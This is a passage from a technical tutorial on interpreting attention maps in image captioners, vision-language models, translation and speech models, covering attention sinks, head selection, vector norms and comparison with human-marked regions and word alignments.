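The map for "bird" is the row labelled with the token before it, because the model uses that row to choose "bird". The model computes the row labelled "bird" after it has written the word, and uses it to choose "flying". Drawing the "bird" row instead is a natural mistake. It is hard to notice because the query in that row comes from the token "bird" itself, so the weights may fall on the bird even more neatly than those in the correct row. The map for the caption's first word is easy to leave out because its row belongs to the prompt, often to a formatting marker at the end.

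A simple way to check which row is correct is to replace "bird" with "plane" in the finished caption and run the model again. The row labelled "bird", now labelled "plane", will usually change, but the correct row will not, apart from rounding, because text tokens in a decoder-only model cannot read from later ones.

In a transformer with a separate encoder, row labels taken from the decoder's input are one word behind the output. As Cornia and colleagues describe, the decoder's input during training is the caption with a start marker in front, and its target is the same caption shifted by one position. This problem does not arise in the 2015 captioner if the software saves each step's weights with the word produced at that step.

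A lag of one word can also be real. In one of Cornia and colleagues' examples, the region with the skis had the highest score one step before the model wrote "skis". They allow for this by also counting regions that peaked at earlier steps. Allowing one earlier step raised the *M²* Transformer's score from 80.2 to 83.7, though some increase was likely anyway because a wider window gives every noun another chance to match. It is worth running the replacement test to make sure the rows are right before concluding that a model attends to objects early.

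When a word spans several tokens, such as "perched" written as "per" and "ched", each token has its own row of attention weights. Averaging the rows gives one map per word and, unlike adding them, keeps long words comparable with short ones. But the tokens may differ in how much they depend on the image. After "per", the spelling alone may make "ched" almost certain, so the first row is more informative. With "sea" and "gull", the second token determines whether the word is "seagull" or "seaweed". The model's probabilities show which token was uncertain, and that token's row is worth drawing separately.

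### From image tokens back to pixels

The row covers the whole sequence, so the next step is to pick out the weights for the image tokens and arrange them in the image grid. This requires the position of the first image token, the number of rows and columns in the grid, and the area each token covers. In many current models the grid changes with the shape of the photograph, and a map with the wrong number of columns shows diagonal stripes. Some models also insert a separator token after each row of image tokens. If the separators stay in, each row shifts one cell further than the row above.

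A model may represent a large photograph with several grids of tokens. InternVL3-8B represents a picture of 448 by 448 pixels with 256 tokens, arranged 16 by 16. Park and colleagues' largest picture, 1,792 by 1,344 pixels, takes 3,328 tokens, which is 13 grids. Twelve grids represent tiles that together cover the picture, and the thirteenth represents a small copy of the whole. Each part of the photograph is therefore represented by both a tile token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels, and a token from the small copy, which covers 112 by 84. A map made from the tiles alone misses any weight on the small copy. To include that weight, one can spread it over the pixels each token covers and add it to the tile map, or draw the two maps side by side.

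You can check the arrangement by changing the pixels in one small area and seeing which image token's vector changes most as it enters the language model. This does not rely on attention weights, so it can catch a layout error even when the map looks sensible. It also shows how far the change spreads to other tokens. In a VLM whose image encoder is a transformer, each image token can contain information from anywhere in the picture, so the areas that different tokens draw on overlap at least as much as in the 2015 captioner.

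### All heads or a few

One row still gives a separate map for each head in each layer, 1,152 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combine such maps for models that answer questions about charts. For each answer token, they aggregate the weights on the image tokens across every head and layer, then place the totals on the image encoder's grid of patches. The method is fast, needs no gradients and prevents researchers from picking only the heads whose maps look good. Hutchinson and colleagues also tested their maps by deletion.

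When a map combines several heads, rescaling each head's image weights before adding them gives a different result from adding the raw weights first. Suppose one head has 50 percent of its weight on the image, all of it on the bird, and another has 1 percent on the image, all of it on the sky. Adding the raw weights gives the bird 98 percent of the combined map. If the software first rescales each head's image weights to sum to one, the bird and the sky get 50 percent each, even though the second head has almost none of its weight on the image.

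Even with raw weights, averaging over many heads can hide a few informative ones. If 20 of the 1,152 heads each put half their weight on the bird, those weights sum to 10. The other 1,132 heads produce about the same total on an irrelevant patch if each puts 0.9 percent of its weight there, as can happen with an attention sink.

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the average map in LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, but two individual heads in layer 14 consistently highlighted the object that a phrase described. They call such heads localization heads and find them without using any marked objects. To do this, they take the weights from the last token of the phrase and apply two criteria to 1,000 pairs of images and phrases.

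The first criterion is the share of a head's attention weight that falls on the image. This share is small for most heads, and the cut-off for LLaVA-1.5-7B was only 24 percent. The share should appear next to any map from a VLM, because rescaling the image weights hides it.

The second criterion is whether the weight forms a single clump. Kang and colleagues mark every cell above the map's mean as bright, group the bright cells that touch, and compute the spatial entropy

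$$H = -\sum_n p_n \log p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the bright cells that belong to group $n$. Twenty bright cells in one group give an entropy of 0, two groups of ten give 0.69, and twenty isolated cells give 3.0. For each image, they list the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that pass the first criterion. The three heads that appear most often across the 1,000 images become the localization heads.

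One way to locate an object is to blur the attention maps from three of the model's heads, add them and draw a box around the largest bright area. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. On a standard set of photographs and descriptions, LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 87.2 percent this way, close to the 87.8 percent of Shikra-13B, a vision-language model trained to output boxes. On a related set, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right only 2.9 percent of the time when it had to write the coordinates itself, but 82.3 percent of the time when the box came from its three heads. The weights can therefore show where an object is even when the model can't write its coordinates correctly.

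The choice of heads made a large difference:

| How the heads were chosen (LLaVA-1.5-13B) | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| Most weight on the image, same heads for every image | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy, same heads for every image | 31.3% |
| Both criteria, chosen again for each image | 67.4% |
| Both criteria, same heads for every image | 87.2% |

Choosing the heads with the tidiest maps separately for each image lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, because a neat clump of attention can fall on the wrong thing. Picking the best-looking of a thousand maps carries the same risk. Using more heads does not always help. On the related task of outlining the object, the average score over ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. Blurring mattered much less, since boxes from LLaVA-1.5-13B were right 85.5 percent of the time without it and 87.2 percent with the best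 setting.

Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model needs its localization heads. Park and colleagues ran this kind of test on what they call visual retrieval heads, the heads that put the most weight on the correct object while the model is writing its answer. Switching off the top 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced the share of correct boxes from 86.1 percent to 7.5 percent. The model still formatted its boxes properly but put them in the wrong places. Switching off 20 random heads left the share at 86.0 percent. Visual retrieval heads mattered more than localization heads in all four models where Park and colleagues compared the two.

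The same heads also affect other tasks. Switching off the top 20 lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about objects' attributes from 74.8 to 51.0 percent. Park and colleagues tested boxes and questions rather than free captions, so someone explaining a caption should first repeat the switching-off test on captions. Ranking the heads takes little data, since 5 to 10 images with marked objects gave nearly the same top 20 as 200 images.

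Heads rank higher when they put more weight on the object, so the maps from top-ranked heads will tend to look right even when the word depended on something else. Switching these heads off shows that the model's performance on a task depends on them, but not that any one map explains a particular word.

These results also help with the choice of layer. The top 20 heads were in layers 14 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in layers 17 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-8B, which uses the same language model as Qwen3-VL-8B but a different image encoder, shares 18 of its top 20 heads with that model. A set of heads found in one VLM is therefore a good starting point for another built on the same language model. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also support using later layers, since highlighting the image regions picked out by deep-layer attention improved accuracy in several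 families of VLMs. Kang and colleagues leave out the first two layers.

The appearance of the maps is a weaker basis for choosing a method. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* lets users select a range of layers and adds up the gradient-weighted maps across them. It uses addition instead of attention rollout's multiplication because adding "captured more interesting artifacts". That is a judgement about the pictures, not a test of what the model used.

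Averaging all heads and selecting a few can produce similar maps. In the examples Park and colleagues show, the average over all heads falls on the right object. So does the average over only the 20 visual retrieval heads, but the average over the remaining heads largely misses it. Kang and colleagues' average may have been noisy because they used an older model and took the attention from the last token of the phrase. Redrawing an average without its top-ranked heads takes little extra work and shows how much of the map depends on them.

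## What the weights leave out

Even a correctly drawn attention map shows only multipliers. How much a weight affects the word also depends on the vector it multiplies and on where that vector's contents came from. Some information reaches the word without being multiplied by an attention weight.

### The size and direction of a vector

In the four-region example, the logit for "bird" rises by 1.10. Multiplying each region's weight by the score of its vector shows that the bird contributes 1.20, the sky −0.15, the water 0.03 and the empty corner 0.02. The bird and the corner have equal weights, but the bird contributes sixty times as much. The sky has a larger weight than the water, but it lowers the logit.

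A region's contribution also differs from the effect of deleting it, because after a deletion the softmax divides that region's weight among the remaining regions. Deleting the corner raises the bird's weight from 0.399 to 0.665 and the total from 1.10 to 1.80. The model would then give "bird" a higher probability, even though the corner's own contribution is slightly positive.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, split up the output of a transformer's attention head in a similar way. They write it as

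$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f$ applies the head's value matrix and then its share of the layer's output matrix. Their measure of what position $j$ adds is the length of its term, $\|\alpha_j f(x_j)\|$, also known as its norm.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the product of each weight and the length of its transformed vector in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two pieces of text, and that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the marker's transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), which keeps the product small. For ordinary tokens, weight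 and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, though their weights were no smaller. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22 percent around their average, so the correction is modest for most tokens and large for a few.

A few tokens can decide where an attention map peaks. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues linked each English word to the German word with the highest value and compared these links with ones people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using raw weights and 25.0 percent using the lengths of the weighted vectors. The improvement came mainly from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors.

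A norm measures a vector's length, not which word the vector supports. A long vector from the sky may make "bird" more likely, make "plane" more likely or affect neither, and a map of norms would show the sky's contribution as a positive amount in every case. Two heads can also add equal and opposite vectors from the same position, so that both vectors have large norms but their sum is zero. For a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add up the heads' vectors for a position before measuring the length.

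### How often the brightest input has the wrong sign

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often a highlighted input works against the model's answer. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer, which should fall if the input supported that answer. They counted a violation when the weight was positive but confidence rose. They removed inputs by cutting them out, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a blank, and averaged the results over several datasets.

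| Method of choosing the top input | Violations, simpler attention models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × vector norm | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The simpler models have a single attention step, as the 2015 captioner does. The transformers answered questions about photographs, and the region with the most weight in their last layer had the wrong sign almost as often as a random region did.

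Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show that an input lowers an answer's score. A gradient can, because it estimates how the score would change if the weight grew slightly. On one set of questions about photographs, the violation rate was 40 percent for raw weights. Multiplying the weights by only the gradient's sign reduced the rate to 27 percent, multiplying by only its size reduced it to 25 percent, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 6 percent.

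The test counts any rise in confidence, however small, so an input that barely matters should fail it about half the time. Confidence can also rise because weight moves to a more useful region, as in the example of the empty corner. These rates therefore don't mean that 45 percent of bright regions strongly oppose the answer. Raw weights did carry some information about importance, since removing larger groups of top-weighted inputs lowered the transformers' confidence by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 for random groups.

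### Attention sinks in vision-language models

BERT's separator marker is an attention sink, and image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the group that identified localization heads, noticed that some image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B had high attention weights whatever the word was. In one photograph, the same irrelevant patches had high weights for both "knife" and "cup".

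Most of these patches were in the background. Their hidden vectors had extreme values in the same two entries as the start-of-text token, a well-known sink. Kang and colleagues classed a token as a sink if either entry was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. When they blocked attention from the text tokens to the visual sinks, the model performed almost as well as before. Blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens made performance much worse.

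Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, investigated what turns an image token into a sink. They gave ten VLMs from four families questions about small details in large photographs and measured the attention from the question's tokens to the image. Each photograph came with a box around the object the question was about. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average weight of an image token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of some 3,300 image tokens received 66 percent of the weight on the image in the layer where sinks were strongest.

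Seven of the ten models had strong sinks, and whether a model has them seems to depend on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, and sinks received 2 percent of the image's attention weight in the first and 24 percent in the second.

Language models already have a text sink, which in Qwen3-VL-8B is the first token of the prompt. A weight depends on how well a position's key matches the query, so Zhang and colleagues compared each image token's key $k_j$ with the text sink's key $k_s$, after subtracting the average image key $\bar k$ from both:

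$$c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar k)\cdot(k_s-\bar k)}{\|k_j-\bar k\|\,\|k_s-\bar k\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the models with sinks whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, the typical sink scored between 0.95 and 1, while other image tokens scored near 0. The measure separated sinks from other tokens almost perfectly in all seven models with sinks. The size of the hidden vector, which is close to the earlier criterion, failed to separate them in Google's Gemma 4 models.

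They then changed the keys to test whether this alignment causes the weight. In three models built on the Qwen3 language model, removing the part of each sink's key that pointed along the text sink's key reduced the sinks' share of the image's weight to zero. Removing a random direction hardly changed it. In these three models and in Pixtral-12B, eight random image tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the image's weight when they were given the text sink's key. These tests used only 20 photographs and one layer per model, but the effects are too large for the small sample to explain.

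To clean a whole map, Zhang and colleagues find the tokens with $c_j$ above 0.5 in every layer and set the component of their keys along the text sink's key to the median for image tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the text sink's share of the question's attention from 57 to 67 percent and left the model's answer unchanged on 99 percent of questions. Before the edit, the brightest image token was never inside the box. Afterward, it was inside for 47 percent of the photographs, and in InternVL3.5-8B for 72 percent. The objects gained no attention, but became the brightest part of the map because the edited tokens no longer outranked them.

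The edit has little effect on the model's answers because the sinks contribute so little to the attention output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they received about 70 percent of the attention weight on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but the vectors they added were only 11 percent as long as the attention output. Like BERT's separator token, they have large attention weights and short value vectors.

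Gemma 4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and in these tests the text sink was outside the window for the question tokens. A few image tokens acted as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and they supplied most of the attention output in those layers. Removing them from a Gemma 4 attention map as meaningless would therefore remove something the model uses.

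### Why masking the brightest tokens can remove the object

Zhang and colleagues left the models unchanged and blanked out the brightest tokens in the maps for 100 photographs. They then counted how often the brightest remaining token was inside the box, averaging over the upper half of each model's layers.

| Model | Raw map | Tokens above 100× blanked | Tokens above 10× blanked | Keys edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
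| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 5% | 61% |

InternVL3-8B has almost no sinks, and 85 percent of its tokens with more than 100 times the weight an even spread over the image would give are on the object. Blanking those tokens removes the right answer. The object boxes in these photographs cover about 0.3 percent of the image tokens. If a model put a third of the image's weight evenly on the object, each object token would have about 110 times the weight from an even spread over the image and would look like a sink.

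Lowering the cut-off makes the problem worse in most models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, some sinks have only 10 to 100 times the weight they would get if attention were spread evenly, but so do many tokens on the object, so no cut-off on weight alone can separate the two.

Sinks differ from other bright patches in that they hardly change with the text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the sets of sinks before and after overlapped by 73 to 92 percent. For a caption, one can compare the maps for "bird", "over" and "water". A patch that is equally bright in all three is probably a sink, though a photograph with one dominant object could produce the same pattern. Looking at other layers and heads also helps. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token was inside the box for 80 percent of the photographs in the best layer and for none in the layer with the strongest sinks. Heads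 with a lot of weight on sinks tended to have little on the object.

It is less clear whether the attention that goes to sinks hurts the model's use of the image. Kang and colleagues moved 60 percent of the sinks' weight to other image tokens in selected heads, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects rose from 84.8 to 85.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues spread the sinks' weight over the rest of the image in Qwen3-VL-8B, which raised attention to the object as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. The models and questions differ, so both results may hold. In either case, the bright patches in the original map are weak evidence of what the model used.

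### Weight at the border of the image

Position also affects a patch's weight. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) ran four VLMs on 1,800 image-question pairs and averaged the weights over the tokens the models generated. For any group of patches, they divided its share of the image's weight by its share of the patches, so a ratio of 1 means no preference.

The models put extra weight on the outermost ring of patches, which people found less relevant than the rest of the image. The ring scored between 1.18 (InternVL3.5-8B) and 1.50 (GLM-4.1V-Thinking), and the rest of the image between 0.82 and 0.95. The patch with the highest average was always in a corner. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was the top left corner, at 6.64. By the same measure, the boxes people drew around the regions that mattered for each question scored 0.53 on the ring and 1.14 inside it.

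These averages do not explain the preference, and sinks that happen to lie near the edge would produce part of it. The preference also does not seem to be what limits the models' performance. Berger and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward for attending to a rectangle in the centre, and it averaged 63.4 over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without that reward.

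The border effect makes it risky to compare raw weights between positions. A gull in the corner may look brighter on the map than one in the middle only because of where it is. Averaging a model's maps over a few hundred unrelated photographs shows how much weight each position usually gets. Dividing a new map by that average, which has to come from the same layers and heads, shows which patches are unusually bright for their position.

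### What a hidden vector has already absorbed

A hidden vector contains information about more than its own patch or word, and each transformer layer mixes information across positions again. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) give this as one reason not to use attention to rank inputs. They argue that the weights describe one point in the computation, while gradient-based and similar methods usually follow the whole path from input to output.

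Suppose that in one layer, the token for a patch of sky gets 80 percent of its new content from the bird token and 20 percent from itself, while the bird token stays unchanged. In the next layer, the model generates a word with 90 percent of the attention weight on the sky token and 10 percent on the bird token. That layer's attention map mostly highlights the sky, even though 82 percent of the content used for the word originally came from the bird (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82).

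In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector, and found that the tokens mix heavily. Most hidden vectors could still be matched to the token they started from, although less reliably in later layers. A vector can gather a lot of context and still keep the identity of its own word. A high attention weight at a position is therefore some evidence about the word or patch there, and better evidence in early layers than in late ones.

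Brunner and colleagues also showed that a head's output may not determine its weights. Suppose three positions have value vectors that are single numbers: 0, 1 and 2. Putting all the weight on the second position gives an output of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, even though no position has weight in both.

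Different attention weights can produce the same output whenever the number of tokens a head attends to exceeds the dimension of its value vectors by more than one. With 1,000 tokens and 64-dimensional value vectors, a fixed output puts 64 constraints on the weights, and requiring them to sum to one adds another. That leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. A VLM with a thousand or more image tokens is far above this threshold, but a short sentence is not.

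*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replies that this analysis ignores how the model produces the weights. They come from queries and keys, and the keys come from the same vectors as the values, so the model may be unable to compute many of the alternative maps. The paper also proposes a design with longer value vectors, in which the layer adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. The software still returns the weights the model computed, but the possibility of alternative maps makes it uncertain whether the output needed the weights to be where they were.

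### Routes around attention

A word's attention map leaves out some of what influences that word. In the 2015 captioner, the previous word, the LSTM's memory and the starting state all affect the word without passing through the current attention weights. In a transformer, each layer adds its attention output to the vector already at that position, so information that an earlier layer took from the photograph is still there even when a later layer puts no weight on the image.

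The earlier words of a caption can also carry information about the image. By the time a VLM writes "water", the vectors for "flying" and "over" contain whatever those positions took from the photograph. A row with little attention weight on the image therefore doesn't show that the model ignored it.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, built a captioner that makes one of these routes visible. It divides the photograph into 49 regions and gives the decoder an alternative to all of them, the visual sentinel, which is a vector read from the LSTM's memory $m_t$:

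$$s_t = g_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the LSTM's current input and previous state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sentinel gets an alignment score of its own, and a softmax over all 50 scores gives it a weight $\beta_t$. The decoder then receives

$$\hat c_t = \beta_t s_t + (1-\beta_t)\,c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the ordinary context vector from the 49 regions. The share taken from the image is $1-\beta_t$. The symbol has the opposite meaning in the 2015 captioner. The gate there only shrinks the context vector, whereas the sentinel puts something else in its place.

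Lu and colleagues call $1-\beta_t$ the visual grounding probability. In their examples, it was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" and low for "of". The same word could score differently depending on context. "A" scored high at the start of a caption, where the right word depended on whether the image showed one object or several, and much lower in "on a table". "Phone" scored fairly low because it often follows "cell".

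A version of the model trained without the sentinel spread its weights for "of" around the border of the image, because the weights had to sum to one across the image. Adding the sentinel improved the captions, raising the model's COCO score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 1.029 to 1.085.

A word's average grounding probability depends on the training captions as well as on the word. Lu and colleagues trained the same design on a second collection of photographs, Flickr30k, and ranked the words that the two collections share by this average. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.48. "Sheep" and "railing" scored high on COCO but not on Flickr30k, while the reverse was true of "hair" and "run".

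Even for a single caption, $1-\beta_t$ is only the image's share of $\hat c_t$, and the word depends on more than $\hat c_t$. The decoder adds its state $h_t$ to $\hat c_t$ before it computes the logits, and $h_t$ does not pass through the gate. The LSTM also receives an average of the whole image at every step, so its state and memory contain visual information, and so does the sentinel. If $\beta_t$ were 1, the decoder would take nothing from particular regions at that step, but the word could still depend on the image. Vector size is a problem here too. With $\beta_t$ at 0.5, a sentinel vector three times as long as $c_t$ would supply three quarters of the combined length.

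Current VLMs have no sentinel, and the nearest equivalent is the share of a row's weight that falls on image tokens. Text sinks can make this share misleadingly low, and visual sinks can make it misleadingly high. Suppose a row has 57 percent of its weight on the text sink, 20 percent on the image and 23 percent on other text. The image then has almost half of the weight outside the text sink. But if two thirds of the image's weight is on visual sinks, only about 7 percent of the row's weight is on the rest of the photograph, less than a third of what the other text receives.

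## How to compare a map with regions and alignments marked by people

Researchers can score an attention map by how well its weights agree with marks made by people. People draw a box around the bird, link each word of a translation to its source word, or note when a speaker starts and finishes a word. This agreement measures the map's plausibility. Researchers can average it over hundreds or thousands of words instead of relying on selected pictures, as the early papers did.

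### Attention correctness

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, scored the maps of the 2015 captioner. Attention correctness is the share of a word's attention weight that falls inside the region people marked for it:

$$AC(y_t) = \sum_{i \in R_t} \alpha_{ti}$$

Here $R_t$ is the marked region for the word $y_t$. In their illustration, the box covers four cells with weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, so the score is 0.54. Whether that is good depends on the size of the box. If the grid had 25 cells, even weights would score 4/25, or 0.16, and 0.54 would be more than three times that baseline. If the box covered 60 percent of the picture, even weights would score 0.60, and 0.54 would be below the baseline.

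The edges of real boxes cut through the map's cells, so Liu and colleagues enlarge the 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels before adding up the weights. A phrase such as "a group of people" has one box but four maps, one for each word, and they use the highest of the four scores. This favours long phrases a little, since even random maps would have more chances to score well. They report that averaging the scores instead does not affect their main conclusion.

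Liu and colleagues used test data from Flickr30k Entities, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, in which annotators drew boxes for the noun phrases. A captioning model often words its captions differently from the human ones, so they scored it in two ways. First, they fed it the human captions word by word and recorded the attention weights at each step, which gave up to 14,566 phrases from 1,000 photographs. Second, they let it write its own captions and scored only the noun phrases that appeared word for word in a human caption, about 900 phrases.

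| Phrases scored | Even weights | Ordinary training | Training on marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human captions | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| From the captioner's own captions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Own captions, small boxes | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Own captions, medium boxes | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Own captions, large boxes | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

On human captions, the ordinary captioner scored 0.38, only 6 percentage points above even weights, so most of its score reflects the size of the boxes. Small boxes are the most informative. For these, the captioner put twice as much weight on the object as even weights would, though three quarters of the weight still fell elsewhere. For large boxes it scored 0.81, which is only 7 or 8 points above even weights.

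The gain over even weights was larger on the captioner's own captions than on human captions, partly because this setting keeps only phrases the captioner got right. Another reason may be that the captioner computes the weights before each word. If a human caption has "dog" where the captioner would have generated "man", the map may stay on the man, which would lower the score.

To train the weights on marked regions, Liu and colleagues added a second loss. It compares the attention weights with a target map $\beta_t$, which is even inside the box and zero outside:

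$$-\sum_i \beta_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$$

Words without a marked region, such as "is", add nothing to this loss. COCO outlines 80 kinds of object but doesn't link phrases to regions, so they matched nouns to object names by word-vector similarity. The matching was imperfect, linking both "girl" and "woman" to every person in the picture. It also linked "kitchen" to the spoons, so they gave scene words a target spread evenly over the picture instead.

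The captions improved slightly. BLEU-4 rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO, and METEOR rose by 0.1 and 0.3. Liu and colleagues also sorted the test photographs into thirds by attention correctness. BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the top third and 25.4 in the bottom third. They present this as evidence that better attention goes with better captions. Box size could produce the same pattern, because a photograph filled by one large subject has a high baseline and is probably easy to describe.

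The captioner of Pedersoli and colleagues, which learns the position and shape of its own regions, reached similar scores without any marked regions in training:

| Captioner | Human captions | Its own captions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary training | 0.384 | 0.520 |
| Liu and colleagues, marked regions | 0.433 | 0.579 |
| Pedersoli and colleagues, Flickr30k | 0.402 | 0.611 |
| Pedersoli and colleagues, COCO | 0.424 | 0.685 |

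Only the scores on human captions are directly comparable, because every captioner is scored on the same phrases. In the last column, the phrases that count depend on the captioner, so one that mentions large things will score higher. Pedersoli and colleagues do not report what even weights would score on their phrases, so it is unclear how much of the 0.685 comes from better maps.

### Word alignment in translation

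A word alignment is a set of links between source words and the translated words that correspond to them. (It is different from an alignment score, the number that goes into the softmax.) Annotators mark unambiguous links as sure and doubtful ones as possible. To compare an attention map with these links, researchers usually link each translated word to the source word with the largest weight. They then compute the alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000:

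$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

$A$ is the set of links from the map, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together. A rate of 0 is perfect. Suppose a model translates "Ich habe das Haus gesehen" as "I saw the house":

| English word | Sure link | Possible link | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ich | | Ich |
| saw | gesehen | habe | habe |
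| the | das | | Haus |
| house | Haus | | Haus |

Of the map's four links, two are sure and three are either sure or possible. There are four sure links to find, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 0.375. The calculation uses only the position of each word's peak weight, so "house" would count as correct whether "Haus" had 30 percent of the weight or 99 percent.

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compares two recurrent German-to-English models on 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned. One model passes information from the previous step's context vector to the next attention step. It had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.37 and a BLEU score of 27.2, while the model without this connection had an AER of 0.60 and a BLEU score of 23.9. GIZA++, a standard statistical aligner, had an AER of 0.31. These results suggest that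 weights closer to the human alignment make better translations, but a breakdown by part of speech makes that conclusion less clear.

| Word being written | Share of weight on the aligned source words |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 73% |
| Noun | 68% |
| Adjective | 66% |
| Adverb | 50% |
| Verb | 49% |
| Pronoun or determiner | 45% |
| Particle | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

People linked each verb to 1.2 source words on average, but the model put half of its attention weight for verbs on other words. Of that half, 16 percent fell on adverbs and negation, and 9 percent each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. All of these words could help the model choose the right verb and its form. On average, the model also predicted verbs better than nouns, although its maps for verbs were further from the human alignment.

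Ghader and Monz conclude that the extra attention captures useful context. Their comparison between verbs and nouns is weak support for this, because many nouns are rare and hard to predict wherever the weight falls. Comparisons within each class are better evidence. The model tended to predict nouns better when its weights were close to the human alignment, but for verbs the two were only weakly related. Some of the extra attention still looks more like an attention sink than use of context, since punctuation received 14 percent of it for verbs and 28 percent for conjunctions.

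A whole map can also be shifted. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the weights in six translation systems with links from fast-align, an automatic aligner. The source word with the largest weight matched fast-align's link 72.5 to 78.0 percent of the time in five systems, but only 14.9 percent in the German-to-English system. In their example, every peak appears to be one position away from the expected word.

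The German-to-English system still translated well, even though its attention map looked wrong almost everywhere, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. Reading the wrong row of the attention matrix could produce such a shift, but the same procedure gave ordinary results for the other five systems, and Koehn and Knowles had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. Each hidden vector also carries information about the surrounding words, so the decoder could have learned to get a word's content from the vector next to it.

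With a transformer, one must also choose which layer's weights to compare. In *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) averaged the attention weights across heads in each of the six decoder layers of a German-to-English model. From bottom to top, the alignment error rates were 90, 91, 95, 41, 33 and 56 percent. The fifth layer was also the best for the two other language pairs they tested.

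They then trained one arbitrarily chosen head in that layer to align words, while the rest of the model learned to translate as usual. Using the fifth layer's links as training labels reduced the error rate from 32.6 to 25.4 percent. Giving the head access to the whole translation reduced it to 20.2 percent, and using labels from GIZA++ reduced it to 16.0 percent, lower than GIZA++'s own 18.9 percent.

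In a larger German-to-English model, the complete method reduced the error rate from 66.8 to 17.5 percent, while the BLEU score stayed at 33.1. The map went from mostly wrong to mostly right, but translation quality stayed the same. One possible reason is that the model can ignore the trained head. Garg and colleagues supervised only one head so that the model could rely on the others if needed.

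Their best maps also come from a second pass through the decoder, which takes the complete translation as input, including the word it is aligning. The model did not have this information when it generated that word. The map can show very well which words correspond, but it does not show how the model produced the translation.

### Word times in speech

Speech recognition puts attention alignment to everyday use. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has an encoder that produces one hidden vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio and a decoder that writes the transcript. Its word times come from the decoder's attention weights over those vectors:

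1. Save the weights from selected heads in a matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each 20-millisecond frame.
2. Average the heads and rescale the columns.
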